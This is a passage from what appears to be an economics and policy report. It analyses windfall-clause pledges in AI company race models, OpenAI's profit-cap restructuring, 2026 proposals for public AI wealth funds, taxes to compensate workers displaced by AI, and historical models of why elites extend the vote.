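The 2020 schedule takes about 10% of a company's profits if they equal 2% of world output, and about 18% if they equal 10%. Even if they equaled all of world output, the company would give away only 47%. The clause O'Keefe and colleagues drafted could raise huge sums, but in this model it would do little to make the race safer. A pledge would have to be several times larger to change the race much, and companies would be much less willing to sign it.

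### More dangerous races and late signing

Bova and colleagues found that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. To show this, they calculated how much a company could dislike the donations and still prefer a pledge of the whole prize to no clause. The table applies their formula to four races.

| Race | Expected safety without a clause | Highest dislike of donations at which companies would pledge everything |
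|---|---|---|
| Two companies, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 77% | 0.42 |
| Five companies instead of two | 55% | 0.67 |
| μ = 1 instead of 2 | 58% | 0.56 |
| e = 1 instead of 0.5 | 58% | 0.71 |

In a race among five companies, a company would pledge the entire prize even if it valued the donations less than a rival's victory. This is because it has only a one-in-five chance of winning, and without the clause there is a 45% chance that nobody gets anything.

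The paper also compares an early clause with a late one, which companies sign after they learn each other's capabilities. A late clause can be no larger than the leader needs to reach full safety. The leader with a safety level of 0.6 could reach full safety with a pledge of about 49%. Bova and colleagues report that an acceptable late clause is often easier to find than an acceptable early one. They infer that companies that signed early would have no incentive to leave once they knew who was ahead.

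Their equations don't support that inference for the first race in the table. In 56% of cases, the leader's lead is at least 0.5, so it would be completely safe without a clause, and the clause only reduces its payoff. With half the prize pledged, as in the worked example, the leader would prefer to cancel the clause in 62% of cases. The paper acknowledges that an already safe leader loses from a clause, but its averages count these cases as ones where a late clause is acceptable, because the recommended pledge is then zero. With five companies, the leader would want to cancel in only about 30% of cases. An early pledge therefore needs strong legal protection most in races that are already fairly safe.

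### What happens when the assumptions fail

Bova and colleagues assume that everyone signs. They suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no signatory is at a disadvantage. However, this lets a single company block the clause, and it doesn't deal with new competitors that appear later. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if a company signs alone, investors may prefer rivals that can keep all their profits. They suggest paying recipients in shares, which would let the company offer new investors a stronger claim on its profits. They admit that the project may not be worth pursuing if no design can avoid such perverse incentives.

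The model also assumes that the winner pays, and doubt about this weakens the pledge's effect on the race even before anyone has broken a promise. If both companies think the winner is only 50% likely to pay, the pledge in the worked example raises expected safety to 81% instead of 86%, and each company's payoff to 0.60 instead of 0.62.

In the model, a disaster destroys all value for everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which a company's failure wipes out only its own earnings. In each round, a company can advance 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and each unsafe round adds to its own risk of failing at the end and losing everything it has earned. A company in this game has little reason to share profits to make its rival more careful. The argument for a profit-sharing clause is therefore much stronger if companies fear a shared catastrophe than if each fears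 only its own lawsuits and product failures.

Bova and colleagues also assume that a company can't make windfall profits without risking disaster. In the worked example, the clause raises a company's payoff by about 0.045 in a risky race but lowers it by 0.025 if the profits would have come safely anyway. Companies can therefore expect to gain from the clause only if they think at least 35% of the possible routes to a windfall are risky.

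Other models of the race give different results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines when companies deploy a dangerous system too early for fear of being second. If they share the prize equally, that fear disappears, and each company decides as if it had no rival. The paper recommends a windfall clause for this reason. But its result requires the loser to receive half of the prize. The 2020 clause gives money to good causes instead, so a company that cares only about its own profits would race just as hard.

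Some companies might slow down without any pledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of behaviour it studies, the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which companies race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high.

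Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to hold back, while Armstrong and colleagues find that information can increase the danger. The results probably differ because each company in Armstrong's model chooses its safety level only once, so it mainly uses information to judge how closely its rival is following. When companies can respond to each other over time, they can also use information to see whether a rival has slowed down. A pledge would probably work better alongside some way of checking each company's progress.

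### Who chooses the recipients

A company that won the race and chose who received its donations might value them as much as its own profits. The pledge would then reduce the pressure to win only if the losers preferred those donations to the winner keeping the money. Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that managers would probably control the donations in practice. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company. Without a pledge, he can spend 10% of its profits as he likes. If the company gives away half of its profits and he chooses the recipients, he has 5% of the profits for himself and another 50% for causes he favours. He can't spend the 50% on himself, but he can use it to support his political projects.

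His rivals may hate those projects. Larks notes that many technology executives are politically active and disagree with one another, so a clause like this could make each of them more determined to win.

In the race model, pledging half of the prize lowers expected safety from 77% to 69% if the winner values donations it controls as much as its own profits and the loser finds those donations nearly as bad as a disaster (0.9). The same pledge raises safety to 86% if both companies only mildly dislike the donations.

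Larks suggests that all companies name the same recipients in advance, such as every person on Earth in equal amounts. One reader replied that the 2020 report proposed independent trusts, which managers would not control. Larks answered that he knew of no company that had set up such a binding trust, and that managers would greatly influence its design. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest giving companies some say over the spending to encourage them to sign. That could make the clause easier to adopt but worse for safety.

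### Ways out of the promise

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would look hard for ways to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues considered several obvious ones. A company might move profits to a subsidiary or a sister company, so they propose that the pledge bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. It might also pay shareholders before the recipients, but the law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's debts.

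A company that had signed a pledge might sell its most valuable AI to a company that had not. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose from any sale below the full value. This argument holds if the price is accurate and a court knows what the company has sold.

John Bridge, then a law student, thought English courts would often fail on the second point. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, he imagines a major shareholder who privately believes that one of the company's business units has an 80% chance of triggering the clause. The shareholder arranges for the company to sell the unit to another company in return for shares, which go directly to the seller's shareholders. To undo the sale, the clause's intended recipients would have to prove that the unit was worth enough to trigger the clause, that the seller broke its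 duties deliberately or carelessly, and that the buyer acted in bad faith.

Damages might not help them much either. English courts ignore losses that depend on "remote speculation", and a judge may think it fanciful that a company will soon earn 1% of world output. A company close to a windfall could then choose between paying what it pledged and facing a lawsuit it might well win. Lawyers call it *efficient breach* when a company saves money by breaking a contract and paying damages.

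Bridge suggests letting a panel of experts estimate the damages. He also suggests that the company promise a special class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. He doesn't think any of his remedies is foolproof. His analysis covers only English law, and he stopped work on the project in 2023, so a specialist might find better answers.

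In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge also warns that competition authorities might treat industry-wide adoption as an unlawful arrangement between rivals, which would make the clause void. He thinks this unlikely but advises companies not to publicise their signatures loudly or urge competitors to join. But a company would need publicity to earn goodwill from signing, and in Bova and colleagues' model the clause has no effect until every competitor has signed.

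The AI researcher Jan Leike raised a more general problem in a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the windfall clause*. He wrote that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape one year's payment, while those who draft the clause today might have $10 million. He doubted that courts had ever handled a case in which one side outspent the other by more than about 1,000 to 1, let alone a million to 1.

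The figure is smaller under the 2020 schedule, but still very large. If world output were $100 trillion, the company would owe about $2.3 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that on lawyers to avoid paying. One reader also replied that extra spending on lawyers eventually makes little difference, because the outcome depends on the judge and the evidence.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company this powerful might bribe or threaten officials instead of arguing in court. They suggest giving the recipients shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They also admit that the clause leaves control of advanced AI in private hands, and they are "not very confident" that companies should adopt it.

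### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI is the best available test of whether such promises last. It began as a non-profit and in 2019 set up a company to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the non-profit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this arrangement as a precedent for their clause. OpenAI had helped fund their report, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address in it.

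In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace its cap on investors' profits with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. Investors also wanted the change, and SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of the year. This suggests that investors thought their profits might reach the cap.

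OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. The foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Its percentage falls whenever the company issues new shares to others, though its stake can still grow in value.

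Whether the foundation gained from the restructuring depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps would have let investors and staff take a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the cap and would now get $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the cap and would now get $2.6 trillion, before any extra shares. The break-even point is about $1.35 trillion. The restructuring therefore gave the foundation more if OpenAI has ordinary success, and probably much less if it produces a true windfall, which is the case the cap was meant for.

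OpenAI negotiated a change to the cap while it was losing money and needed investors. Leike had feared a different failure, in which the company became too rich for the courts to enforce the cap. Public officials bargained for the non-profit, which received one of the largest charitable endowments in the world, but people elsewhere who might have benefited from the cap had no say. An independent recipient with a contract could have refused to give up its claim, although it would have faced the same argument that the company needed the money to compete.

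### What other companies and founders have promised

As of late 2026, no leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors. Press accounts of the accord mention no duty to share profits.

The largest recent promises come from individuals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that Anthropic had promised to match those donations. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have all signed the Giving Pledge, a public but not legally binding promise by very rich people to donate at least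 half of their wealth. Founders Pledge, a separate scheme for entrepreneurs, legally binds its members to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares.

Personal pledges could raise a lot of money, but they are unlikely to slow a race. A founder who owns 5% of a company and gives away 80% of that stake donates 4% of the company's value, or $40 billion if the company is worth $1 trillion. In the worked example of a race, a pledge of 4% of the prize would raise expected safety by less than one percentage point, even if the rival company liked the causes it funded. Founders usually choose the causes, and rivals may not like their choices.

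## Compensating people whose income falls

Pledges from AI companies and their founders are voluntary, so a worker who loses income to AI has no claim to the money. A government can create such a claim by taxing those who gain from AI to compensate those who lose. This leaves everyone better off only if the taxes and payments don't waste too much of the gain.

### When lower wages can still leave everyone better off

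Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, begin by imagining that people could insure themselves against new inventions before knowing whether they would be workers or inventors. Those who gained from AI would then owe money to those who lost. Nobody sells such insurance. Insurers can't easily write contracts about machines that don't exist yet, inventors know more than anyone else about what is coming, and once the danger is obvious, the premium alone would make workers poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore see compensation as a substitute for the missing insurance market.

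If a government could move money from winners to losers at no cost, it could ensure that any invention that raised output made everyone better off, and workers would have no reason to oppose such inventions.

In practice, the taxes that fund transfers can lead people to invest less or hide income, and the resulting loss may be so large that workers stay worse off even after the winners give up their whole gain. Korinek and Stiglitz can't rule this out, but they think it is less likely if a government also uses other tools, such as competition law, wage subsidies, public jobs and shorter patents. Shorter patents let consumers benefit sooner from lower prices, but they also give inventors less reason to invent.

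Without transfers, workers gain only if the invention increases demand for their labour. A machine that does exactly what a person does reduces that demand. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, of which they earn 60 and the owners of capital earn 40. In a standard model where labour always earns 60% of output, adding one machine that can do a worker's job raises production by about 0.60, which goes to the machine's owner. Human wages fall by 0.24 in total, and the owners of the existing capital gain 0.24. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a tax on this windfall could restore wages without discouraging investment, because the owners invested before they expected the gain. If nobody compensates the workers, it is rational for them to resist the machine, as the Luddites did.

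These results are about broad groups. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that almost any invention hurts somebody, such as a rival inventor, so a change that harms no individual is very hard to find.

### How large a tax would keep workers whole

This report's own simple example illustrates what compensation might cost. Suppose output is 100 today, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. AI then cuts labour's share to 10% while output doubles, so workers receive 20 and owners receive 180. Bringing workers back to 60 would take a transfer of 40, or a tax of about 22% on capital income. Owners would keep 140, three and a half times what they had before.

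| Output, as a multiple of today's | Wages | Capital income | Tax that keeps workers whole | Left for owners | Share of revenue that could go to waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 108 | 44% | 60 | 29% |
| 2 | 20 | 180 | 22% | 140 | 71% |
| 5 | 50 | 450 | 2% | 440 | 98% |

The last column shows the largest share of tax revenue that could be lost in transfer while still keeping workers at their original income and owners at or above their original 40. If output were 1.2 times today's level, a tax system that lost a third of what it raised could not leave both groups better off, but almost any system could if output were five times today's level.

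Restoring workers' old income is a modest aim, because they would get none of the growth. In the last row, the owners would have eleven times their old income. Keeping workers' share of output at 60% would require a tax of about 56% in all three rows.

The calculation leaves out several things that make compensation harder, including tax avoidance and slower investment. If owners hid half of their income when output doubled, the tax on the other half would have to be 44% instead of 22%. If the prospect of the tax slowed investment so that output rose only to 150 instead of 200, the rate would have to be 33%.

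Delaying compensation could be worse, because the necessary tax is highest when the gains are smallest. Wages may fall years before output rises much. Korinek and Stiglitz describe how better farming methods in the early twentieth century cut crop prices and farm incomes. Many farmers could not afford to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what the cities made, so urban workers suffered too. In their account, the innovations helped cause the Great Depression. Waiting for growth before compensating people may therefore reduce growth.

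Finally, someone who receives their old wage for doing nothing could still be worse off if the job gave them dignity or purpose. Korinek and Stiglitz say that in this case, subsidising jobs would be better than handing out cash. They add that most people live meaningful lives after they retire, which suggests that work has good substitutes.

### What to tax

Korinek and Stiglitz think the long run could make compensation easier. Once machines can replace workers and build more machines, labour is no longer scarce. If the economy could also produce unlimited amounts of everything else it needed, wages might not fall, and labour's share would shrink only because other incomes grew. But the supply of land is fixed. As machines multiply, they take up land that people also need for homes, which pushes up its price, so real wages fall and landowners collect the gains.

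If AI raises the incomes of people who own scarce, fixed resources such as land, a government can tax those gains without reducing output. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, whereas taxing factories means fewer get built. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that AI could replace workers and still be a Pareto improvement, as long as the government can tax the owners of these fixed resources.

For a long time, there may not be enough of this income to tax. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources. When output doubles in the example above, 5% of it is only 10, and workers need 40. Taxing away all of this income would fully compensate workers only once output had quadrupled. Governments would also struggle to take all of it, because it is hard to separate the value of a field from that of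 its irrigation system.

Trammell and Patel want to tax all capital to limit inequality, a larger aim than restoring wages. They expect that once machines can do all work, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when that happens and save the most. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% own no shares. Many poorer families' main asset is a house, which is of little use to an automated economy. They conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, is "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

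The proposed tax would be global because investors can move their money between countries. If one country raised its tax and investors put all their new money in another, the second country would have twice as much capital after about ten years at a 5% return. If automation raised returns to 100%, this would take a year at most. Robot factories would also not need to be near skilled workers, so investors could build them almost anywhere.

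Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that even a global tax could hurt workers. Savers want a certain return after tax, and if they can't get it they spend their money instead. If they insist on 5%, a 20% tax means capital must earn 6.25% before tax. Businesses then use less capital, and workers with less equipment produce and earn less.

Giving workers the revenue may not solve this. In a textbook version of Albrecht's model, where capital earns 40% of income and savers always require the same return, a 20% tax eventually lowers output and wages by about 14%. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be about 2% poorer than without the tax. If capital earned 90% of income, the same tax would eventually shrink output by 87%, and workers would lose more than half their income. The 22% tax in the example above is therefore safe only if owners don't greatly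 reduce their saving.

They probably wouldn't respond as strongly as they do in that model, and the full effect could take decades. Albrecht's objection also applies only while wages depend on how much capital there is. If machines did everything, workers would have no wages to lose and would gain from any revenue. Albrecht doubts that the economy will reach that point, because fast progress makes equipment obsolete quickly, perhaps at a cost of 30% of its value each year, and investors stop adding machines once the return no longer covers that loss. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70% or 80%.

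Some taxes do little to discourage saving. In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out in equal sums, would not discourage it at all. They don't think this tax is enough on its own, because wealth would still become concentrated. They also favour taxing large inheritances, since about half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. For the smaller task of compensating workers for lost income, it seems best to tax land, monopoly profits, consumption and large inheritances first, and to tax the ordinary return on new investment only if these don't raise enough.

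### Ways to collect and pay out the money

Governments could also take a share of ownership instead of a share of income. A public fund that owned 22% of all capital would receive as much as a 22% tax on capital income would raise.

| Instrument | How it collects | How it pays out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Takes part of owners' income or wealth each year | Through the government's budget | Owners may save less or invest abroad |
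| Public wealth fund | Buys shares or receives them from companies | Dividends to citizens, or money for the budget | Pays little until the fund is very large |
| Shares given to citizens | Transfers ownership once | Dividends, or the price if people sell | People may sell too early and too cheaply |
| Claims to space resources | Divides up what nobody owns yet | Rent, or the price if people sell | May produce no income for decades |
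| Cash payments | Needs one of the other instruments to fund it | The same sum to everyone, or more to those who lost most | Equal sums undercompensate people who had high wages |

Equal payments are simple, but they make full compensation more expensive. Suppose the better-paid half of workers earned 45 of the original 60 and the other half earned 15. When output doubles, their wages fall to 15 and 5. Splitting 40 equally brings their incomes to 35 and 25, so the better-paid half is still worse off than before. Fully compensating that half with equal payments would require the government to raise 60, through a tax of 33% instead of 22%.

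Alaska has run the longest test of a public fund that pays citizens directly. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend. It was $1,000 in the first year, reached $3,284 in 2022, when it included extra money for energy costs, and was $1,000 again in 2025.

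*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with a job, but it raised the share in part-time work by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people chose to work less while the extra spending created jobs for others. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell mainly to people elsewhere, which fits this explanation.

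Alaska's experience is good evidence that small, permanent payments don't stop people from working. It is weak evidence about a payment that replaces most of a wage, because hardly anyone can live on a dividend of $1,000 or $2,000 a year. It also shows that politicians can cut a dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which reduced each payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto.

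*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, suggests an "Inheritance Day", which Drexler proposed in 1986. Everyone alive on that day would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources in space. No existing owner would lose anything, so Peterson and colleagues expect less opposition than taxes meet. Dividing the resources this way would also prevent a wasteful race to occupy asteroids and planets first. People would have to provide for children born later out of their own shares.

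Peterson and colleagues would hold most of each share in trust at first and release it gradually, because few people have experience managing such property. They admit that nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be, since people would value different parts of it differently. Governments would probably also need a new agreement before they could hand out territory in space, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim it.

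The claims might also be worth very little when people needed the money. If a claim will be worth $1 million in 50 years and investors expect 10% a year from other investments, it would sell for about $8,500 today. If an AI boom raised the expected return to 30%, the claim would sell for about $2. Claims to distant resources could make people's descendants rich, but they would do little to replace wages lost in the next decade.

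### Proposals made in 2026

Several politicians and AI companies proposed public funds in 2026. OpenAI proposed one in an April policy paper, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* notes that the paper left open where the money would come from. According to The Decoder, the paper also called for higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* had been more specific. It proposed taxing large companies each year at 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares, and privately owned land at the same rate.

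Altman has since suggested that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI each give the US government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value this at about $800 billion. They object that the plan would use up the fund. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and the price rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have no shares left. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds $2.2 trillion and now contributes more to the national budget than oil does.

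Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill for a sovereign wealth fund that would pay dividends to Americans and fund housing and other public needs. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported the release of the bill's text in June. The government would take 50% of the major AI companies, a stake that Sanders puts at $7 trillion, according to Cameron (2026) in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. Cameron opposes the idea and argues that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually supply such funds. Oil, for example, stays in the ground until somebody pumps it, whereas AI companies constantly need new investment, and investors may hesitate if they expect the government to take half.

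If each fund were permanent and paid out 4% of its value a year to about 340 million Americans, Altman's would give each person about $95 a year and Sanders's about $820. In the example above, a worker who earns $60,000 loses $40,000 when output doubles. The shares would probably be worth much more by then, but even if they rose tenfold, Sanders's fund would pay each person only about $8,200 a year.

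Anthropic plans its own fund. According to The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, the company would set aside 5% of its shares and add 2% for every 50% it grows above a baseline. The fund could give to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, but could not make political donations. The company filed for a stock-market listing in late October, and the details could still change.

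Other countries are at an earlier stage. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), but the government has not adopted the idea. According to Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, the fund would collect returns when public money, data or infrastructure helped a company succeed, and could pay into savings accounts for young people. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has told two ministries to study a similar fund, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. His government has not said who would pay for it, who would qualify or when it might start. As of late 2026, none of these national proposals appears to have become law.

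### Countries that own little AI capital

All these calculations assume that a government can tax the people who gain, but many of them may live in another country. Suppose a country's output is 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to local people who own all the capital. AI then doubles output, but foreign companies own most of the new machines and end up with three-quarters of the capital. Wages fall to 20, foreign owners receive 135, and local owners receive 45. If the government taxed local owners to replace the 40 that workers lost, those owners would be left with 5, down from 40. The country's own people now earn 65 in total instead of 100. Unless the government can tax the foreign owners, output would have to more than triple before it could restore everyone in the country to their previous income.

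International Monetary Fund estimates suggest that AI will hit poor countries less directly but also benefit them less. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024) estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries and 26% in low-income ones. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., 2025) found that AI's boost to growth in rich countries could be more than double that in low-income countries, and that better preparation and access to the technology would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

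Unlike these studies, Trammell and Patel assume that machines will replace nearly all labour. They expect poor countries to stop catching up, because imported equipment would no longer make their plentiful labour more valuable. Minerals and oil would help some of these countries, but foreigners can own much of a country's natural resources, as in South Africa, where they own about half.

A government can still tax what happens inside its borders, such as sales of AI services to local customers. Such taxes can provoke the countries where the companies are based. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country that hosts data centres can also set conditions. Google's $15 billion investment in Malaysia includes 600 million ringgit for water supply, only about 1% of the total, and AI training for 1,000 people. Countries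 without data centres can't ask for such contributions.

A government could also buy shares in foreign companies before they become more valuable. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians will gain if AI makes those companies rich. But a poor government would have to take the money from schools and hospitals that need it now, and some of the fastest-growing AI companies have not sold shares to the public.

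Help could also come as technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that mobile phones have improved incomes, education and public health in low-income countries, without many of the conditions and distortions that come with foreign aid. Cheap AI doctors and tutors might do the same, though they would not replace lost wages.

That leaves payments from rich countries to poor ones. Trammell and Patel think these would become more valuable than they are today, but consider them an even more utopian hope than a global capital tax. No treaty obliges any government to make such payments, though cost would not be the main obstacle. Low-income countries together produce less than 1% of world output, so even if AI eliminated every wage in them, replacing those wages would cost less than 1% of current world output.

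## Why those who hold the gains would concede

Owners with enough political influence could refuse to pay compensation, even where it would be cheap, and keep the whole gain from AI. The best-developed account of why powerful people make concessions comes from the history of voting rights.

### Why European elites gave up power

At the start of the nineteenth century, a rich minority governed Britain. Over the next hundred years, that minority extended the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that it did so to prevent a revolution.

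In one model of why elites extend the vote, poor people usually have no chance of overthrowing the government, but a war or an economic crisis occasionally gives them one. The elite can try to calm them with money, but the poor know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the crisis passes, so they may revolt while they can. If the elite gives them the vote instead, they become the majority and can set taxes themselves, even after the crisis. This costs the elite more than temporary payments would, but less than a revolution.

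Suppose 80% of people are poor. The government can tax at most half of all income before people start hiding it, and it divides the revenue equally among everyone. A revolution would destroy nearly half of the economy and leave the rich with nothing.

| Yearly income | Poor person | Rich person |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes or transfers | 10 | 60 |
| Highest possible tax | 15 | 40 |
| After a revolution | 13 | 0 |

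If the threat of revolution returned every year, the elite could keep its power and credibly promise the poor up to 15 a year, because it would always have the same reason to keep the promise. If the threat would never return, the poor could expect 15 this year and 10 in every later year, so they would do better to revolt. When people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the break-even point is a threat that returns in about 56% of years. Temporary payments are enough if the threat returns more often than that, but if it returns less often, the elite must extend the vote under Acemoglu and Robinson's condition.

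The condition needs a qualification, because a single year's payment may persuade the poor to wait if they expect to get the vote the next time they pose a threat. In this example, that could work if the threat returns in more than about 11% of years. Between 11% and 56%, the outcome is less clear because the payment works only while the poor believe the vote will follow.

Well-organised workers may therefore be less likely to win political power, because the constant threat they pose makes promises of money believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Bismarck introduced a welfare state in the 1880s but did not give workers real control of the government. Workers gained that control only after military collapse in 1918 brought Germany close to revolution.

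### How well the theory fits the record

British politicians often said openly why they extended the vote. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, told Parliament he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded the next reform, which enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Redistribution followed. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

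Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both of Britain's main parties saw extending the vote as unavoidable and competed to shape the terms. A rival explanation is that politicians extended the vote to win elections. Disraeli's Conservatives did pass the 1867 reform after opposing a milder one, but their reform added far more voters in the towns, where the party was weak, than in the countryside, and they lost the next election.

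Later researchers tested the theory on more countries. *Workers of the world, unite!*, by Aidt and Peter Jensen, uses revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened European rulers would have felt between 1820 and 1938. The results are consistent with the theory, and there is some evidence that wars also led to reform. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports similar patterns in Africa and in Britain in 1832.

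In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examines every transition to democracy since 1800 and finds that theories of deliberate choice, including this one, can help explain at most about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that led to it.

In its background paper for the economics prize shared by Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) replies that Treisman defines mistakes very broadly. He also counts nearly half of his cases against the theory because one authoritarian group replaced another before the transition, although nobody knows why the new rulers then gave way. By his own figures, popular mobilisation came before at least 75% of the episodes. Another study found conflict over the distribution of wealth in more than half of about 60 transitions between 1980 and 2000.

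So public pressure seems to matter even where nobody made a careful bargain. This weakens the hope that AI's owners will share the gains because they calculate that sharing is in their interest. If two-thirds of past transitions depended on rulers' mistakes, better advice and surveillance might have prevented many of them, and AI could supply both.

### Why nobody can simply pay rulers to govern better

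If bad policies waste so much, citizens could in principle pay their rulers to adopt better ones. Acemoglu argued in a 2003 paper that such deals fail because neither side can commit to keeping them. The example below adds numbers to a simple version of the argument from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

Suppose that 10 rulers govern 90 citizens. A citizen can produce 10 in the open, where the rulers can take everything, or 6 in hiding, where they can take half. All the citizens hide and keep 3 each, or 270 in total, and the rulers take the other 270. If the rulers could promise low taxes, the citizens would produce 900 in the open. They could then pay the rulers 450 and keep 450, so each group would be 180 better off.

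But once the citizens have moved their work into the open, the rulers gain by taking all 900. If the rulers give up power first, the citizens no longer have a reason to pay them the 450. So a deal that would benefit both sides fails whichever side acts first.

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested this kind of problem in a laboratory in *The Political Coase Theorem*. The theorem holds that people who can bargain freely will agree on efficient policies, whoever has the power. Participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. A laboratory game is very different from a dictatorship, but the result supports the view that the difficulty lies in making promises credible as well as in agreeing on a price.

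Stronger promises would also have a political drawback. In the Academy's model, an elite that can make binding promises never extends the vote, because it can buy peace without giving up control. If AI systems could one day enforce agreements between governments and citizens, citizens might get a reliable income but have less say over everything else.

### Losing money and losing power

Powerful groups sometimes oppose a new technology that would make their country much richer. In 1850, the United States had 14,518 km of railway and Britain had 9,797 km, while the Russian Empire had 501 km. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that such groups mainly fear losing power, not money. A group strong enough to block a technology could usually allow it and tax the proceeds instead. Groups that only lose money, such as the Luddites, tend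 to lack the power to block it.

In their model, a ruling monopolist blocks a rival's better technology if

(q − s)T + P − sX > C

Here q is the monopolist's chance of staying in power if it blocks the technology, and s is its chance if it does not. T is what it collects from citizens while it rules, P is its profit from the old technology, X is the tax it could collect from the new one, and C is the cost of blocking.

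Suppose that T is 50, P is 10, X is 20 and q is 90%. If the new technology doesn't affect the monopolist's hold on power, s is also 90%, and the left side is 0 + 10 − 18 = −8. The monopolist welcomes the technology, even though its business will disappear. If the technology cuts the monopolist's chance of staying in power to 50%, the left side is 20 + 10 − 10 = 20, and the monopolist will pay up to 20 to keep the technology out.

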